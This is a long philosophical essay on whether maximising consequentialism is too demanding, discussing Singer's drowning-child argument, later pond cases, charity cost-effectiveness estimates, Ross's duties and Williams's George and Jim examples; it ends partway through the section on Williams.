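# Is maximising consequentialism too demanding? Giving, personal life, career and diet

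## What the theory requires and what the objection says

Maximising consequentialism is the view that an act is right only if no available alternative has a better outcome, judged impartially, giving equal weight to equal interests whoever has them. Its best-known form is utilitarianism, the theory of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, which measures outcomes by happiness or welfare alone. The demandingness objection is that a moral theory is mistaken if it requires unreasonably large sacrifices from people. Philosophers raise it most often against maximising consequentialism because, in the world as it is, that theory seems to require a comfortably-off person to give most of her money and free time to people who need them more.

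The demandingness objection is older than its name. Sidgwick, quoted in Tanyi's *The Case for Authority*, noted that critics attacked utilitarianism from two opposite sides. Some called it base, because they confused it with selfish pleasure-seeking. Others, more plausibly in his view, accused it of "making exaggerated demands on human nature". *Introduction to the Special Issue on Demandingness in Practice* (van Ackeren and Derpmann 2019) dates the rise of the present debate to around 1970. Peter Singer's 1972 essay on famine relief and Bernard Williams's 1973 critique of utilitarianism still supply many of its examples.

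### Three parts and one evening

The definition has three parts. First, only outcomes count, so breaking a promise or telling a lie matters only through its effects. Second, everyone's welfare counts equally. The online textbook chapter *Introduction to Utilitarianism* states that a given quantity of well-being has the same value no matter who enjoys it. Third, the agent must do the most good possible, so an act that does a great deal of good is still wrong if the agent could have done more.

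In the utilitarian version, for each act *a* open to a person at some moment, let V(*a*) be the total welfare that would result, summed over everyone the act affects. Then *a* is right if and only if V(*a*) ≥ V(*b*) for every other available act *b*. The agent's own welfare is included in the sum and has the same weight as anyone else's.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* illustrates the result with someone who comes home and could either watch television or volunteer at the food bank. Volunteering would do more good, so watching television is wrong. But if she could do still more good by delivering medical aid in Africa, volunteering at the food bank is wrong too. In invented numbers, television might be worth 2 units of welfare, the food bank 30 and the medical aid 500. The theory ranks the food bank far above television, but both are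 wrong because neither does the most good she could do.

This is why the theory has no room for supererogatory acts, which are morally good but go beyond what duty requires. A supererogatory act has to be better than some other permissible act. Maximising consequentialism permits only the best act, or any of the acts that tie for best, so no permissible act is better than another. Most people would call the evening at the food bank generous and optional, but on this theory it is either obligatory or wrong, unless it ties for best.

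Two further features make the requirement severe. First, a person must keep giving as long as each gift helps others more than it hurts her, which may leave her about as badly off as the people she is helping. Second, she must give up her life if doing so would save just two others, and in principle for any net gain at all. Douglas Portmore, whom Tanyi (2015) cites in *Moral Demands and Ethical Theory*, sees this second feature as the theory's distinctive fault, since other theories sometimes require a person to give up her life, but this one would require it for a single extra unit of welfare.

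Sauchelli (2025) points out in *Rule Consequentialism and Demandingness* that impartiality and maximisation can each make a theory too demanding without the other. A theory that let people favour themselves heavily but still required them to maximise would forbid them ever to settle for less than the best for themselves, and a critic could fairly call that excessive. A theory that required only a moderate amount of good, but strict impartiality in distributing it, would make a parent treat her own child and a mass murderer as equal candidates for help. Maximising consequentialism combines both requirements, so a reply that relaxes one may leave the other in place.

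### The argument in steps

Tim Mulgan, a philosopher who has written at length on the problem, gave the objection its standard form in a 2001 book. The Seven Pillars Institute's *Demandingness Objection* reproduces it. In outline:

1. Consequentialism makes demand D.
2. D is an unreasonable demand.
3. So consequentialism makes unreasonable demands.

Tanyi turns this into a case against the theory by adding that if a moral theory makes unacceptable demands, we have reason to reject it. A "reason to reject" is weaker than a refutation, so a theory with enough in its favour might still be acceptable despite one unwelcome implication.

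The letter D stands for whatever sacrifice a given story describes. In one of Tanyi's stories, there is an envelope on your desk addressed to a reputable famine charity, and you must put all your money in it because each dollar will do more good there than anywhere else you could spend it. In another, you are about to spend a pound on chocolate when you remember a charity so effective that even a small contribution helps save a child from a crippling illness. Giving up one pound is trivial, but the same reasoning applies to the next pound and every one after it, so you end up very poor. Mulgan's favourite case, in the doctoral thesis that preceded his book, Mulgan (1994), *The Demands of Consequentialism*, is milder and therefore harder to dismiss. A woman he calls Affluent, who already gives significant sums to charity, can afford either to donate to an aid agency or to buy her children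 music lessons. She buys the lessons, which is wrong according to the theory.

Premise 1 depends on facts as well as on principle. In a world without mass poverty, the same principle might require very little. Tanyi observes that in the actual world poverty is widespread, few people donate much and political institutions fail to fill the gap, so the best thing a well-off person can do with spare money is nearly always to give it away.

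Premise 2 makes a normative claim that can be read in two ways. A demand may be unreasonable because morality does not require the sacrifice, or because the person lacks decisive reason to make it, whatever morality requires. Most of the literature uses the first reading. On that reading the premise comes close to a flat denial of the theory, so the objection depends on the evidence for the premise, which is mostly intuition about cases. Case, in *Rethinking Demandingness*, quotes Liam Murphy's remark that such demands "strike just about everyone as absurd". Hardly anyone disputes that people have this reaction, but defenders of the theory dispute whether it is a good guide to what people owe each other, since those who have it are usually the ones who would have to make the sacrifices.

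How demanding a theory is usually depends on the cost to the agent, meaning what she loses by doing what the theory requires, though some recent writers also count difficulty or the narrowing of options. Even if cost is the right measure, van Ackeren and Derpmann list three points at which a demand might become too great: when it pushes the agent below some absolute level of well-being, when the loss is too big in itself, or when the benefit falls short of some set multiple of the cost. These tests can give different verdicts. Suppose a lawyer earning £200,000 gives away £120,000 and saves many lives with it. Her loss is large, but the demand passes the other two tests because she remains comfortable and the good she does is many times what she gives up. A cleaner who must give away her last £50 to produce £60 worth of benefit loses less money, yet the requirement on her seems harsher.

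### Killing one to save two

Another main objection to consequentialism is that it permits too much. If killing one innocent person would save two others, and nothing else changes, killing has the better outcome and the theory requires it. Most people think the killing would be wrong because they accept a constraint, which is a moral bar on doing something, such as killing, even when it would have the best outcome.

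The two complaints are easy to confuse because one example can prompt both. In Williams's example, the theory would send George, a chemist, to work in a weapons laboratory even though his principles forbid it. George thinks it would be *wrong* to take the job, whereas someone who declines to give away her savings thinks only that she is allowed to keep them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same distinction between the intuition that a person does no wrong by refusing to die for two strangers and the intuition that she does wrong by killing a stranger to save two.

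The clearest sign that the objections are separate is that only one of them applies to the well-known theory of W. D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher and critic of consequentialism. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross argued that people have several distinct duties, which he called prima facie duties. Each counts for or against an act, and any of them can give way to a weightier one. They include keeping promises, repairing wrongs one has done, returning services and not injuring others. He thought the duty not to injure was more binding than the duty to help, and held that people do not in general think it justifiable "to kill one person in order to keep another alive". He also thought that a tiny gain could not override a duty. If keeping a promise to one man would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for another man, Ross thought the promise should be kept.

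So Ross's theory does not permit too much. But his list also contains a duty of beneficence, the duty to benefit others as distinct from not harming them, and he placed it under a general principle of producing as much good as possible. Where no special obligation such as a promise or a debt of gratitude applies, he concluded, "we ought to do what will produce most good". The woman with the free evening has made no promises and owes nobody a favour, so Ross's theory requires her to go wherever she can do most good, just as consequentialism does.

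Ross's other duties offer her little relief from beneficence, since they are further obligations, mostly to particular people. A promise to visit a friend might keep her from the food bank, but a wish to rest would count for little. His later work is stricter still. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*, he came to hold that a person's own innocent pleasure has no value from her own point of view and that she has no duty to promote it. Utilitarians, by contrast, give her enjoyment of television the same weight as anyone else's. So adding constraints to a theory does not fix whatever is wrong with extreme demands.

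Constraints can themselves require sacrifice. If the only way a person can save her life is to kill an innocent bystander, a ban on killing requires her to die. Few people reject the ban for that reason, which suggests that the size of a sacrifice alone does not make a demand unreasonable.

### Duty, procedure and blame

Many defences of maximising consequentialism rely on distinguishing three things that people ordinarily mix together when they talk about "what you should do". An objective duty is what a person ought to do given the facts, whatever she believes and whether or not she could be blamed for failing. A decision procedure is the set of rules or habits she uses to choose, which may differ from the standard for right action. Blame is a response to the person, and it raises questions about her motives and what good blaming her would do.

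In an example from Mulgan, a woman must press one of two buttons while a computer picks a number from 1 to 100. Button X electrocutes someone only if the number is 100, and button Y electrocutes someone if it is any other number. She presses X, the number is 100, and someone is electrocuted. She did the wrong thing judged by actual results but the right thing judged by probable results, and nobody would reproach her. Ross similarly held that a man who later learns that another act was his duty should admit that the other act was the right one, but may add that he is not to blame. This gap between fact and evidence matters little in the cases behind the demandingness objection, because a well-off donor has good evidence that $1,000 will do more for people who are starving than for her own family.

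A more promising defence concerns how people should decide what to do. Someone who tried to calculate the best act at every moment would make mistakes, exhaust herself and probably give up, so many consequentialists recommend living by simpler rules that people will actually follow. Suppose our television-watcher does the most good over her lifetime if she volunteers every Thursday and does not agonise over the other evenings. Then she has good consequentialist grounds for adopting that rule, and on Tuesday she may watch television without a second thought. Yet if she could have done more good that Tuesday, her act was still objectively wrong. The rule may also be strict, particularly if few other people are helping and her efforts make a large difference.

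Similarly, a wrong act need not call for blame. Utilitarians typically judge blaming, like any other act, by its consequences. The textbook chapter *The Demandingness Objection* recommends praising people who take steps in the right direction, because blaming everyone who falls short of the ideal would discourage them from trying. Mulgan accepts this about the act of blaming someone, but he thinks it leaves out the judgement that she deserves blame. Blaming an innocent person as an example to others might be useful, but it would not make her any more blameworthy.

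Derek Parfit offered a defence that does address the judgement. His character Clare gives her child a benefit when she could have given a stranger a much greater one. Parfit argues that her act is wrong but that she is not to blame, because she acts from love of her child and a person without that love would do worse overall. Mulgan doubts that this excuse applies to Affluent. The aid agency's letter did not surprise her, because she has known for years that she would face such choices. More impartial motives would also have led her to do much more good, even after counting what her children would lose.

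Even where these defences succeed, they do not change the objective duty. A critic who thinks Affluent may buy the music lessons means that she did nothing wrong, not that she was sensible to follow a rule that allowed them or that scolding her would be unkind. A consequentialist who wants to satisfy him has to change the standard of rightness, and one who keeps the standard has to explain why he should accept one of these weaker conclusions instead.

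### Four kinds of answer

Some philosophers answer that the demands are smaller than they look, because people know best how to help those close to them and are of little use to anyone once they burn out. Others, including Singer and Shelly Kagan, answer that the demands are large and correct. Singer argues from the case of a child drowning in a shallow pond. A third group holds that the duty to do good is weaker than maximisers suppose, and requires only a good enough outcome, a fair share of the work, or obedience to the rules that would do the most good if nearly everyone accepted them. The remaining answer is that the duty is strong but limited by a permission. Samuel Scheffler's agent-centred prerogative, for example, lets people give their own interests more than impartial weight, up to a limit.

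Philosophers who claim that the demands are small deny premise 1 of Mulgan's argument, and those who claim that the demands are correct deny premise 2. Philosophers who weaken the duty or add a permission in effect accept the argument against the maximising theory and offer a different theory, though several of them would still call it consequentialist.

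## The drowning child and the ones after

Peter Singer's case for accepting the demands started from an emergency then in the news. By November 1971 poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into destitute refugees. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) put the cost of keeping them alive for a year at £464 million and the aid given so far, from all sources, at about £65 million. He argued that most people in rich countries, who had given little or nothing, were doing something wrong, and that it was a mistake to think of giving as generous and optional.

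### Singer's argument

He assumes that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad, and he doesn't argue for this because he expects most people to agree. He then needs a principle that connects the badness of these things to what people ought to do. He gives it in two strengths:

- Strong principle: if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
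- Weak principle: if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant, we ought to do it.

Singer's illustration is a child drowning in a shallow pond that you are walking past. Wading in will muddy your clothes, which is insignificant next to the child's death, so you ought to wade in. The rest of the argument is factual. A comfortably-off person can prevent deaths by giving to famine relief, and much of what she would give up is no more important than clean clothes. Singer's example is buying new clothes to look well-dressed when the old ones are still warm. So she ought to give the money, and it is wrong not to.

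Singer's argument doesn't require utilitarianism. He counts doing something wrong in itself as a sacrifice of comparable importance, so someone who thinks stealing is always wrong can accept the strong principle and still refuse to steal for famine relief. In *Global poverty and the demands of morality* (2014), Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who defends Singer's conclusion, mentions two more differences from utilitarianism: the principle only requires people to prevent bad things, so nobody has to pay for strangers to have music and art, and it only applies when the bad thing is much worse than the sacrifice.

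Singer himself thinks the strong version is correct and that it seems to require as much giving as maximising consequentialism does, until the giver lives much like a Bengali refugee. He also accepts that people ought to work full time to relieve suffering, easing off only where exhaustion would make them less effective. He offers the weak version because he thinks it is undeniable and would still require people to give up so much trivial spending that the consumer society would slow down and might disappear.

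### What the pond can prove

Nearly everyone agrees that you must save the drowning child because the sacrifice is tiny and the benefit is huge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a similar argument for the maximising duty would have to start from a case in which saving the child means losing both your legs, or saving two children means dying. People don't agree that you are obliged to do either. If donating really is like rescuing the child, the example supports a duty to give substantial amounts, which is already much more than most people think they owe. But it supports only the weak principle, and Singer needs other grounds for the strong one.

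Ord argues that anyone who rejects the strong principle must accept that it is sometimes permissible to let others suffer great harms to secure "incomparably small benefits for yourself". Applied to global poverty, he says, this means letting people die so that you can have more luxuries. He finds both claims supremely implausible. This is a good argument against someone who rejects both the strong and the weak principle, but it is less effective against someone who accepts the weak one. She would give up her luxuries to save a stranger's life, but she wouldn't give up an arm. An arm may not be comparable in importance to a life, but keeping it is not a small benefit.

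Ord also thinks Singer's conclusion seems excessive because people are surprised by the facts rather than by the principle. They hadn't realised that they could prevent so much suffering so cheaply. If he is right, the conclusion should seem less excessive in an imaginary case where everyone knows the facts from the start. The cases with many ponds, below, test this.

### Luxuries someone has learned to need

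The weak principle has its own problem, because "morally significant" is vague. *Moral Significance and Overpermissiveness* (2023) distinguishes several readings. If any loss of welfare counts as significant, the principle requires almost nothing, since even giving up a bottle of perfume costs someone who enjoys it a little welfare. The article adopts a more natural reading, on which something is morally significant if losing it would considerably reduce your welfare.

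It then describes a rich couple who take a luxurious holiday twice a year at the resort where they met. At first the holidays make them only slightly happier. After ten years, they see the trips as special, and missing one would be a real blow, so the weak principle no longer requires them to give the money away. A second, equally rich couple have turned down the same holidays for ten years and donated the money. They would hardly miss the trips, so the principle still requires them to give. The first couple have in effect earned an exemption by taking early holidays that the principle condemned.

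To solve this, the article adds a rule that in a world with very bad things, people ought not to follow lavish pursuits they have deliberately cultivated, however much those pursuits have come to matter to them. This gives the right answer about the couples, but applying it requires already knowing which pursuits are lavish, and the article defines lavish pursuits as ones that are always wrong because they use such vast resources.

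A more direct repair would compare what the couple lose with what their money could do for others. The article rejects a similar reading because of a different example. Selling a cheap gift from a dying loved one might lower the owner's welfare by 100 units and raise a poor person's by 300, and it seems harsh to say that the gift isn't morally significant to her. But a rule that required sacrifices only when others gained at least ten times as much would let her keep the gift, and it could still require the couple to give up the holidays if the money would save lives. So the example counts much more against requiring a sacrifice whenever others gain somewhat more than against comparing gains and losses at all.

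### Is a donation like a rescue?

Singer's argument also depends on there being no important moral difference between the pond and a charity appeal. The four most discussed possible differences are that the child in the pond is nearby, you can see who she is, nobody else can save her, and it's an emergency. Peter Unger examined these in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), which was closely inspired by Singer's article. According to Ord, he showed how to construct, for each difference, a version of the pond that shares the charity appeal's supposedly excusing feature but in which people still think you must help.

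Singer argues that although being close to someone may make us more likely to help, anyone who believes in impartiality cannot discount a person for being far away. Nearness once gave people a better idea of what help was needed, but relief organisations now have experts on the spot. Frances Kamm disagrees. She compares two travellers who can each save a child from drowning by putting money into a machine that scoops the child out of the water. One child is in a pond beside the traveller, and the other is in a distant part of the country. Kamm thinks the duty to the nearby child is stronger. Even if she is right, the distant child still has a strong claim, and a traveller who kept her money instead of saving that child would seem to have done something seriously wrong.

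A donor can't see the person she saves, and usually can't find out who it was even afterwards. An insecticide-treated bed net costs about $6 to provide, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the Against Malaria Foundation saves one life for every $5,500, or roughly 900 nets. Most of the children who sleep under the nets would have survived anyway. But some child is alive who would have died, and it's hard to see why she should matter less because nobody can identify her. If you heard a splash and a cry in thick fog, you wouldn't think yourself excused from helping because you couldn't tell which of the village children had fallen in.

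As for other possible helpers, Singer asks whether you would have less of an obligation to save the child if there were other people standing around the pond doing nothing. He thinks the question answers itself. The article *When Does ‘Can’ imply ‘Ought’?* gives a more discriminating answer, on which the duty to help is stronger for whoever is best placed to do it. Suppose I am wearing expensive high heels and you are wearing cheap gumboots. If you would have gone in had I not, then by going in first I prevent a better rescue, and this weakens my reason to act. A donor on an ordinary salary is not the best placed person to help the global poor, since a billionaire could give the same amount and hardly notice. But a donation only displaces a better one if the billionaire was going to give that money for that purpose. Where many needs go unmet, this is usually not the case, so the ordinary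 donor gets little relief. (A different view, on which each person owes only a fair share whatever others do, limits the duty on grounds of fairness.)

The most serious difference is that the drowning child is an emergency. Fiona Woollard, who argues that some of these differences do weaken the duty, asks us to imagine a woman who comes across a drowning child while on her way to make a donation. The donation will save two lives and can't wait. If saving the child were just one instance of a general duty to do good, she ought to walk on and save the two. Many people think she ought to stop, which suggests that there is a separate, stronger duty of immediate rescue. In that case, our judgment about the pond is evidence about the duty of rescue, and Singer can't simply apply it to famine relief.

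The example implies that a life saved through a donation counts for less than half as much as a life saved in front of you. Even if it counted for a third as much, which the example allows, the duty to give would still be very demanding. Theron Pummer, in *The Rules of Rescue* (2023), denies that the differences matter at all, individually or together. The claim about their combined effect is important because Unger's method of changing one feature at a time can't rule out that several features together weaken a duty when none would alone. On balance, the critics have a reasonable case that donations are less urgent than rescues, but they haven't shown that giving is optional.

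### What one donor would have to give

Suppose a donor has an income of $60,000 a year after tax and could help many people who each live on $1,000 a year. Suppose also that a person's welfare is the natural logarithm of her income, which is a common way of representing the fact that money matters less the more of it you have. An extra dollar then adds about 1/*y* to the welfare of someone with income *y*. So a dollar is worth about 1/60,000 of a unit to the donor and 1/1,000 of a unit to a recipient, which is 60 times as much.

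As the donor gives, her own income falls and each remaining dollar matters more to her. With only one recipient, she would do the most good by equalising their incomes at $30,500 each. But with many recipients, each gift can go to someone who still has only $1,000, so the benefit of each extra dollar to recipients hardly falls.

| Income the donor has left | Given away | Value of the next dollar to a recipient, compared with the donor | Donor's total loss | Recipients' total gain |
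|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $0 | 60 times | 0 | 0 |
| $30,000 | $30,000 | 30 times | 0.69 | 30 |
| $10,000 | $50,000 | 10 times | 1.79 | 50 |
| $2,000 | $58,000 | 2 times | 3.40 | 58 |
| $1,000 | $59,000 | equal | 4.09 | 59 |

The maximising duty requires her to give until a dollar does as much good in her hands as in the recipients', which is when she has about $1,000 left. Softer versions let her stop sooner, but not always by much. If "comparable importance" required her to give only when the recipient gained more than twice what she lost, she would stop at $2,000. If a donation counted for only a tenth as much as a rescue, she would stop at $10,000. She could also stop sooner if she were permitted to give her own interests extra weight, depending on how much.

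These figures ignore that she has to earn the money. Ord notes that donors may need enough to function and dress appropriately to keep well-paid jobs, and Singer makes a similar allowance for overwork. Suppose the donor needs $20,000 a year for rent near her work, transport, decent clothes, food and some rest, and would lose her job if she tried to live on less. If she gives away $59,000 in the first year, she has nothing to give in the second. If she keeps $20,000, she can give $40,000 every year and will have given more by the end of the second year. Under the theory, she should therefore keep the $20,000, but only because she needs it to go on earning. At $20,000 a dollar is still worth 20 times as much to a recipient as to her, so she may not spend any of it on a concert unless the concert helps her go on working.

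Cash transfers are only one way to help. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, recommends four programmes and estimates what each spent per life saved from the funding GiveWell directed to it in 2022–2024. The estimates are $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives for childhood vaccination and $5,500 for bed nets. At those prices, the donor's $40,000 would save seven to eleven lives a year, or about 290 to 460 over a working life of forty years.

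These are averages over past funding, and the next life will probably cost more to save. In 2025 GiveWell generally considered grants that it estimated to be at least eight times as cost-effective as its benchmark, while the money it granted averaged 16 times. If lifesaving programmes have the same gap, a donor who funds the last grant on the list pays perhaps $7,000 to $11,000 per life, about twice the average. The totals in GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* don't easily give a more current figure. Dividing the $427 million directed by the roughly 86,000 lives expected to be saved gives just under $5,000 per life, but the money includes grants for all purposes, while the count of lives covers only grants whose main aims included reducing deaths. None of this makes much difference to Singer's argument, which would still be strong if saving a life cost $50,000.

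### The ponds that follow

In the original story, you save the child, go home and change your clothes. But a donor who saves one child can save another for roughly the same price, and another after that. Suppose each rescue costs her $4,500. The first takes her income from $60,000 to $55,500, a loss many people would accept to save a child's life. After the thirteenth she has $1,500 left. No single rescue required more than $4,500, and each time the child's life was worth far more than the money.

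She won't run out of children to save either. GiveWell (2026) estimates that over four million children under five die each year in poorer countries, and 87.5 per cent of them would survive if death rates there were as low as in rich countries. Large donors help, but not enough to change this. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving and its partner Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, have promised $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028 to programmes that GiveWell recommends. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, expects the extra money to reduce what each further dollar achieves, but expects GiveWell to keep finding far more good opportunities than it can fund. Even if all $4.5 billion saved lives at today's average cost, it would save around a million people over the three years, compared with about 13 million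 young children who would die in that time at current rates.

Travis Timmerman turned the series of ponds into an objection in a 2015 article called "Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown". His character, Lisa, learns that hackers will take $200 from her account every five minutes until she walks into her bank. On the way she finds hundreds of shallow ponds, each with a drowning child. Each rescue takes about five minutes. When she enters the bank, the children she hasn't reached will drown, and the same thing will happen every day for the rest of her life. Timmerman thinks Lisa is morally permitted, at least once in her life, to stop and do something she enjoys even though a child will drown as a result. If so, Singer's principle is false, because she could have saved one more child by giving up $200 and an evening out.

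This case is awkward for Ord's diagnosis. Lisa knows all the facts and can see the children, but many people still think she may stop at some point, so surprise about the facts can't fully explain why Singer's conclusion seems excessive. However, even if she may stop eventually, she might still have to spend most of her days and money on rescues, which is more than nearly any real donor gives. Someone who agrees with Singer can also say that people learn from the story how terrible Lisa's position is and that the child in the last pond has as much to lose as the child in the first.

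Critics who think that Lisa may stop need a rule for when, and a fixed ratio of benefit to cost doesn't provide one. If she must help whenever the benefit is at least ten times her cost, then every rescue meets that test. The whole series meets it too, because the total benefit is also at least ten times the total cost.

Under a lifetime cap, a donor who has given, say, $450,000 owes nothing more. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that she could then permissibly refuse to spend $1 to save a drowning child. That seems plainly wrong, however much she gave before.

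Pummer suggests that the more a person has sacrificed or will sacrifice over her life, the greater the benefit must be to make another sacrifice obligatory. Suppose that losing $4,500 always costs the donor one unit of welfare and that a child's life is worth 1,000 units. (These numbers and the following schedule are invented.) At first she must help whenever the benefit is at least ten times the cost, and this threshold rises by ten times the cost after each rescue. After 100 rescues, costing $450,000, the benefit must be at least 1,010 times the cost. Another $4,500 rescue would provide only 1,000 times the cost, so she may stop. But if she could save the next child for $1, the benefit would be 4.5 million times the cost, and she would still have to pay.

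So Pummer's rule lets her stop where the cap would, but it doesn't let her refuse the dollar. The encyclopedia entry adds that the rule could also increase what someone owes. A person who has spent her life wrongly favouring herself may owe help now in a case where others wouldn't, which might explain why some people feel at retirement that they should "give back". According to the entry, both adjustments need limits, so that no past sacrifice could excuse someone from a rescue that only dirties her clothes.

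The main weakness of Pummer's rule is that it doesn't specify how steeply the requirement should rise. A gentle rise would require the donor to make hundreds of rescues, which is close to the result the rule was meant to avoid, while a steep one would let her stop after two or three. People's intuitions about Lisa suggest that she may stop at some point, but they don't agree on where. The rule gives a coherent structure to the view that past sacrifices count, but anyone who uses it still has to defend the rate they choose.

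### Lives it would be wrong to live

Garrett Cullity, in *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004), tries to show that the extreme demand undermines itself. Suppose it is wrong for the donor to spend $1,000 on her own pleasures when she could give it to people in need. If she gives it to them, they can spend it on pleasures and similar goods for themselves. Cullity argues that if this was wrong for her, it must be wrong for them too, and surely nobody can have a duty to help other people do wrong. The more general version concerns whole lives. Part of the reason to save a child is that she will go on to have friendships and projects of her own. But if she became comfortably off, the extreme demand would require her to sacrifice many of those things to save others, so we would be saving her for a life that it would be wrong for her to live. Cullity concludes that such lives must be permissible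 for her, and therefore for the donor too.

Richard Arneson replies that this objection confuses what is right with what is good. Wrongly obtained pleasure is still a good in a person's life. Recipients are so much poorer that they benefit more from the money than the donor would. In the donor example, giving $1,000 to someone who lives on $1,000 doubles her income and raises her welfare by 0.69. It lowers the donor's by about 0.017, so the recipient gains around 41 times as much as the donor loses. Even if the recipient acted wrongly by keeping the money, the gift would still do more good than if the donor had kept it.

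Arneson's reply works against the version about money, and the example gives another reason to doubt that version. A recipient who lives on $1,000 has nobody much poorer to give to, so under the maximising theory it isn't wrong for her to keep the money, although it would be wrong for the donor.

The version about lives is harder to dismiss. Cullity can say that we don't usually have a duty to help people get things that it would be wrong for them to have. For example, we have no duty to give a burglar his bus fare, even if he would benefit from the burglary. But burglary harms its victims, while a saved child who grows up to live comfortably and gives too little only fails to help. A maximiser will say that her friendships are good for her and that it was right to save her, though she too ought to do more. It is strange to think this about nearly everyone we might save, but it isn't contradictory.

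## George the chemist

The donor in the pond cases loses money by doing what maximising consequentialism requires. George the chemist would gain a salary, so his objection to the theory can't be mainly about money. In their short book *Utilitarianism* (1973), J. J. C. Smart defended the theory and Bernard Williams attacked it, largely through two imaginary men called George and Jim.

### Two offers

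George has just finished his PhD and can't find work. Poor health limits the jobs he can do, his wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such warfare. The older chemist isn't keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George. The job will go to another young chemist, who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal. The older chemist's alarm about this rival is part of why he made the offer. George's wife, to whom he is deeply attached, sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

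Jim is on a botanical expedition when he arrives in the square of a small South American town. Soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, picked at random, as a warning to people who have protested against the government. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If he does, the other nineteen go free, but if he declines, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim has no chance of overpowering the soldiers, and the captives and the other villagers are begging him to accept.

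Maximising consequentialism requires George to take the job and Jim to shoot. Williams thinks the first answer is wrong and the second is probably right. But he objects to the theory in both cases, because it makes both answers obvious and ignores the fact that each person is specially responsible for his own actions.

Some opponents of consequentialism avoid such cases by doubting the facts, for example by asking why anyone should trust the captain. In a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, included in his 1981 collection *Moral Luck*, Williams calls this a "cop-out" as a general line of argument. If Jim refuses, twenty people die. If he shoots and the captain keeps his word with probability *p*, the expected number of deaths is 20 − 19*p*, so shooting lowers the expected number of deaths even if there is only a small chance that the captain is honest.

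George's case is less secure, because taking the job could make matters worse. He might prove good at the research or get used to it, or the laboratory might hire the rival as well. A real George would have reason to question the older man's forecast. But a consequentialist could refuse the job on those grounds too, so Williams asks us to assume the forecast is reliable.

### Answering for what other people do

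Williams traces the theory's answers to what he calls negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are just as responsible for what they allow or fail to prevent as for what they bring about themselves. This doctrine follows from the claim that only outcomes count. If George knows that refusing will lead to a worse outcome than accepting, he is responsible for the worse outcome if he refuses, even though the rival's choices would bring it about. "Responsible" here means only that George has to take the outcome into account when he decides. It doesn't follow that he deserves the same blame as the rival.

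A milder version of this is hard to reject. The passer-by at the pond is responsible for the child's death if she walks on, although she didn't push the child in. But Williams thinks it matters whether the harm comes from water or from someone with plans of his own. If Jim refuses, Pedro kills twenty people because Pedro and his captain intend to, and the captain would be lying if he told Jim, "You leave me with no alternative." Williams thinks it is misleading to describe Jim as affecting the world through Pedro, and more revealing to notice how far Pedro's plans have come to determine what Jim must do.

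He also presents negative responsibility as an extension of impartiality. Most people accept that a benefit to me doesn't matter more, morally, than the same benefit to you. The theory also holds that a harm I produce doesn't matter more than the same harm produced by someone else. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second. Suppose a man thinks the world is better when more people keep their promises, and learns that if he keeps his own promise, several others will break theirs. He can still consistently think he should keep it, because valuing promise-keeping doesn't commit him to managing everyone else's promises.

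This shows that rejecting negative responsibility is coherent, but not that George should reject it. If a dam keeper sees a saboteur open a sluice above a village and could easily close it, the saboteur's guilt does not excuse the keeper for leaving it open. So the fact that someone else would do the harm can't be enough to excuse George. But the keeper can stop the sabotage without joining in, whereas George would have to spend his working days on the research he condemns. Williams thinks the general distinction between acting and failing to act is important but too unclear to settle hard cases, so he turns instead to the connection between a person's actions and his projects.

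### One satisfaction among others

Projects, for Williams, include almost anything people want and pursue: food and shelter, comforts for their families, music, scholarship, political causes. He calls the ones they are most deeply involved in and identified with commitments. Besides loved ones, causes and careers, his examples include a person's own genius and the pursuit of danger. George's opposition to chemical weapons is a commitment in this sense. The argument can be set out in five steps:

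1. Utilitarians want to make people as happy as possible, but people can be happy only if they want and care about things other than happiness.
2. Some of the things they care about are commitments, and people who have them may well be happier than people who don't.
3. Someone who decides as a utilitarian must treat his own commitments as one source of satisfaction among all those he can affect, and must act against them whenever the total comes out higher that way.
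4. How the total comes out depends on other people's projects, including bad ones. If the rival had been lazy, George might have been free to refuse.
5. It is absurd to require someone to treat what he has built his life around as dispensable, merely because other people's projects have made the sum come out against it.

Williams concludes that the requirement alienates George from his actions and the convictions behind them. This is what he means by calling it, "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity". Integrity here is the tie between a person's actions and the projects and convictions he most identifies with, so a person can lose it without becoming dishonest or corrupt.

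Williams's argument concerns only commitments. If George wanted a free evening, Williams would accept the reply that the theory already takes this wish into account and other people's interests outweigh it. Williams thinks this reply is inadequate for commitments, and most of the disagreement is about the fifth step of the argument.

Much also depends on what George is committed to. Williams mentions the abolition of chemical and biological warfare as a cause someone might support. If that is George's cause, taking the job may serve it, since the research would go more slowly with him in the post than with his rival. The theory conflicts with his commitment only if he is committed to having no part in making such weapons, as well as to there being fewer of them. Many serious commitments are partly about one's own conduct in this way. A pacifist usually intends not to fight, and wouldn't enlist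 as a deliberately bad soldier to keep a better one out of the army.

### How to read the objection

Williams later said that he hadn't been trying to disprove utilitarianism by counterexample. The philosopher R. M. Hare had read him that way, as arguing that the theory is false because it gives the wrong answer about George. Williams does think that answer is wrong, but if he had wanted a counterexample, he would hardly have added the case of Jim, where he agrees with the utilitarian.

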